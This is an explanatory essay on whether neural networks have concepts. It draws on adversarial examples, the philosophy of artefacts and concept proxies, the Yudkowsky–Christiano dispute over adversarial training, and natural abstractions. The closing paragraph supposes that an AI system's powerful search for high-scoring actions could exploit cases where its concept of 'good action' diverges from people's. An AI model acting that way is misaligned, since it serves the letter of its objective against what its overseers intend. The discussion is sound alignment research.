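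W. V. Quine argued that people's sense of which things are similar survived natural selection because it helped their ancestors make good predictions. Networks don't have this ancestry, so there is no particular reason to expect them to rely on the features that people notice. Ilyas and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They call adversarial examples a "fundamentally human phenomenon" and argue that the patterns seem strange only because people can't see them.

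Buckner points out that Quine's answer gives us a reason to trust human features but no reason to distrust others. Quine expected mature sciences to abandon the everyday sense of similarity. The patterns that networks use are also more reliable than grue. If emeralds stay green, every prediction based on grue will fail after $t$, whereas non-robust features usually keep working on new photographs unless an attacker interferes.

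### Artefacts of processing

Researchers often treat these patterns either as random noise or as real regularities in the data. Buckner suggests that some may instead be artefacts, which are systematic patterns produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, although the horn doesn't change. This would mislead a naive listener, but someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed.

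Another example is the Gibbs phenomenon. A sum of smooth waves can approximate any repeating signal, but where the signal jumps suddenly from one level to another, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the height of the jump. The overshoot is much narrower with 125 waves than with five, but no finite number of waves removes it. The sum therefore shows accurately where the jump is but has the wrong height there. In a recording of a heartbeat, the overshoot could help a doctor time the beats, but using its height to set a pacemaker's voltage would be dangerous.

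A sports-car perturbation could work in a similar way. It might use a pattern that arises when a certain kind of network processes photographs of cars. Such a pattern would reliably indicate a car until someone produced it without one.

Buckner recommends analysing the same data with several methods to tell artefacts from patterns in the data. A pattern that appears with all of them is less likely to be an artefact. In image classifiers, perturbations transfer well between architectures, which suggests that the pattern is in the photographs, but poorly between training methods, which suggests that the training method helps to create it.

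If the cause is in the processing, researchers should be able to find and change it. For example, image generators used to leave a faint checkerboard pattern in their pictures. Researchers traced the pattern to the way one operation moved across the image and reduced it by using a different operation. They have also found several contributors to adversarial vulnerability, but none that is as easy to remove.

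A network that relies on an artefact may still have the concept of a sports car. An astronomer can pick out bright stars in a photograph by the spikes the telescope adds, and still know what a star is. A forger could fool the astronomer by drawing spikes on a speck of dust. We credit the astronomer with the concept because of everything else they know about stars, so it matters what else the network can do.

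### Relations between concepts

*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) starts from the view that having a concept means having certain abilities and doesn't require consciousness or mental states. Räz distinguishes a concept's extension, the set of things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts. The meaning of "cat", for example, includes being an animal and usually having fur and four legs. The flip shows that the network gets the extension of "sports car" wrong in unusual cases, but it shows much less about whether the network relates sports cars to wheels, windscreens and other vehicles.

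Networks seem to learn relations between concepts. One network trained to label scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar" developed units that responded to aeroplanes, although "aeroplane" wasn't one of its classes. In another network, a car detector combined units for windows, car bodies and wheels. Räz accepts this as evidence that networks learn something of a concept's meaning.

Researchers identify what a unit responds to by looking at examples, and the same examples can fit several concepts. A unit that seems to detect aeroplanes may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Adversarial attacks could help test both descriptions, because an invisible perturbation leaves the aeroplane and the shiny tube in the picture. If the unit stops responding anyway, neither description fully captures what it detects.

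Räz mentions that a network given an adversarial example may fail to represent anything, or may be picking up a predictive pattern or an artefact. The flip alone doesn't show which is happening, but checking related classes could help. If a perturbation towards "sports car" also raises the logits for the ImageNet classes "convertible", "car wheel" and "grille", but not those for "teapot" or "ostrich", it is probably acting on something the network has learned about cars in general. If it raises only the sports-car logit, the connection to cars is more doubtful.

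Boge requires somewhat more than Räz, but animals can still meet the criteria. A concept has to be fairly stable and open to revision, and its owner must be able to combine it with other concepts and use it when the thing isn't there. One of Boge's examples is Alex, a parrot who could answer questions about whether two objects had the same colour or shape, even if the objects were new to him. On the account Boge adopts, having a concept of one colour requires having concepts of another colour and of two contrasting properties of a different kind, such as two shapes, that can combine with the colours. For "sports car", the other concepts might be "van", "parked" and "moving".

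Boge then imagines that Alex has seen only perfect circles but can still recognise a yellow ellipse as round. If Alex failed as soon as the ellipse became slightly longer and darker, Boge would conclude that Alex had only learned to group certain stimuli together. Similarly, networks trained against one kind of attack often fail against another, such as simulated snow or fog. Heavier snow also doesn't always cause more errors, though a system that had learned what a car looks like should do worse as the snow hides more of the car.

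Boge therefore argues that networks have "functional concept proxies" rather than concepts. Something inside a network is a proxy for a concept if it plays the same causal role as the concept in a certain set of tasks, but not in some task outside that set. The network's proxy for "sports car" would work for ordinary photographs and fail for perturbed ones. Boge allows that even an automatic door presumably has a proxy for "person", because its designers built it in. Networks differ from the door in that they develop proxies on their own.

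One of Boge's examples is a network that researchers trained to predict the motion of a pendulum. It summarised the pendulum's past positions in three internal units. One came to track the damping and another the spring constant, although nobody had given the network either quantity. The third stayed almost unused. In *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, Boge and de Regt discuss similar evidence that networks may acquire complex physical concepts independently.

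The flip fits the definition, but people also fail at some tasks outside their usual range, so failure alone can't distinguish a proxy from a concept. Boge's argument depends more on the claim that networks lack the links between concepts that people and parrots have.

That claim is plausible for an ImageNet classifier, but much less so for recent vision-language models. Boge expected that it might be easier to defend attributing concepts to systems with several kinds of input. The commercial models that Jia and colleagues attacked can explain what a sports car is, compare it with a van and answer questions about one in a photograph. They would probably do well on questions like the ones Alex answered. Perturbations still made them describe an unrelated picture in most cases.

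A system can reason well about sports cars and still mistake a perturbed image of a dog for one. The mistake then looks more like an illusion than a missing concept, because the part that processes images passes wrong information to the part that reasons. A classifier with a fixed list of labels has no comparable ability to reason about what it sees, so its mistake is harder to explain as an illusion.

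### Squiggly categories

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, have had a related dispute. They care more about whether a network's categories match people's in situations that training didn't cover than about the word "concept". *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024) describes the worry that a network trained to recognise birds has instead learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace" that contains many obvious non-birds and leaves out many birds.

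Davis illustrates this with an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues that uses points instead of photographs. The two classes are points on spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, which share a centre in a high-dimensional space. After training on a million points, a network made no errors on 10 million new ones. But its boundary between the classes was an ellipsoid, and it was in the wrong place in most directions.

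A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 500 dimensions and the network assigns a point to the outer sphere if

$$\sum_i a_i x_i^2 > 1$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the weights $a_i$ are 1.2 and the other half are 0.4. A typical point on the inner sphere has its length spread over all 500 dimensions, so its sum is close to the average weight, 0.8. On the outer sphere the typical sum is 1.69 × 0.8, or about 1.35. The network classifies both points correctly. A random point would be misclassified only if its sum were about eight standard deviations from the typical value, so random testing would practically never find an error. But a point on the inner sphere that lies exactly along an axis with weight 1.2 has a sum of 1.2, and the network wrongly puts it on the outer sphere. A point on the outer sphere along an axis with weight 0.4 has a sum of 0.68,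 so it is misclassified too. There are errors like these along all 500 axes, and an attacker who follows the gradient would move directly towards them.

On one view, gradient descent is too weak to find the simple rule behind the data, so the network learns another rule that works almost everywhere. The results of Ilyas and colleagues suggest instead that gradient descent is powerful enough to find useful patterns that people overlook. Davis thinks both effects may contribute.

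### Can training remove the squiggles?

In 2018 the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether the problem can be solved. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to keep such squiggles, and thought no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying every perturbed image correctly just takes a larger network and more data than classifying most images correctly, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

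Davis tentatively favours Christiano's view, mainly because of what attacks on robust networks look like. An attack makes a robust digit classifier misread a 9 by removing part of the loop, which turns the 9 into a 7 or a 4. The perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues made with robust networks also changed what people reported seeing.

Later results only partly support Christiano. Networks have become much more robust since 2017, but small perturbations still make the best ones misclassify many images. Reznik and colleagues also found that more robust networks didn't match people's choices any better. Training can therefore remove many squiggles without giving the network the same category that people have.

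Several readers of Davis's essay raised further objections in the comments. One argued that adversarial training only treats symptoms, because networks remain vulnerable to kinds of attack that weren't included in their training. The same reader pointed out that a network often gives a confident answer when the fine detail of an image suggests one class and the overall shape another, even though its confidence should be low.

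Another commenter replied that the conflict becomes less severe as networks get larger. A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters followed shape rather than texture in 87% of cases, compared with 96% for people. This is evidence that large networks weigh visible features more like people do, but not that they resist perturbations. The commenter said that adversarial examples would still exist but look less strange.

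Adversarial training is also hard to apply to a category like "good plan". With images, it assumes that a slightly altered dog is still a dog, so the correct label is known in advance. But a small change can turn a good plan into a bad one, and no simple measure of distance shows which plans deserve the same label.

### Natural and convergent abstractions

The dispute bears on the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to Wentworth's statement of it, most human concepts are short summaries of the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it, and many kinds of mind will arrive at approximately the same concepts. For example, a pedestrian needs to know a car's position, size and speed, but not the arrangement of its molecules. If "sports car" is a summary of this kind, a capable network should learn it too.

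The flip is evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. The transfer of perturbations between networks weakens that version further, because it shows that networks can converge on patterns that people don't use. Agreement among networks therefore doesn't prove that they have found a human concept.

Defenders can reply that the test was unfair. *Abstractions are not Natural* points out that we can expect two systems to form the same abstractions only if they receive roughly the same information. Someone who could only smell would form different abstractions from someone who could only see. An image classifier gets still pictures and a list of labels, while a child can walk round a car, touch it and watch it drive away. *An Ontology of Representations Limits of Universality* goes further, arguing that what current AI systems have in common reflects the human instruments and theories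 that shaped their data rather than the structure of reality.

Another reply is that the network nearly learned the right abstraction. *Natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard* includes a discussion of a network that plays Go. Two rules for handling groups of stones give different results only when a group forms a large loop, which is rare. The network seems to have learned the simpler rule. One participant says that it "almost learned a natural abstraction" but wasn't robust. This is the disjunction problem again, since ordinary games contain very little that could distinguish the two rules.

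*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a forum post from May 2026, proposes the weaker claim that networks and people may form similar categories because they face similar data and pressures, and that the similarity may disappear when those change. In the same way, sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both have to swim fast, not because they inherited the shape from a common ancestor. The post's main example is Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution classifier. One attack on this classifier turned a cloud into a mountain by giving it a dark outline and using the white areas as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and adding spikes.

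A change in how the network takes in pictures evidently brought its categories closer to people's. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that any capable learner will find the human category by itself, but it fits the weaker hypothesis well. It also suggests that the mismatch in ordinary classifiers isn't inevitable.

The writer's larger concern is moral categories. An AI system's concept of a good action might match people's in almost every ordinary case but differ in cases nobody has checked. A powerful search for the highest-scoring actions could find those cases, much as an attacker's search finds an image of a dog that a network classifies as a sports car.
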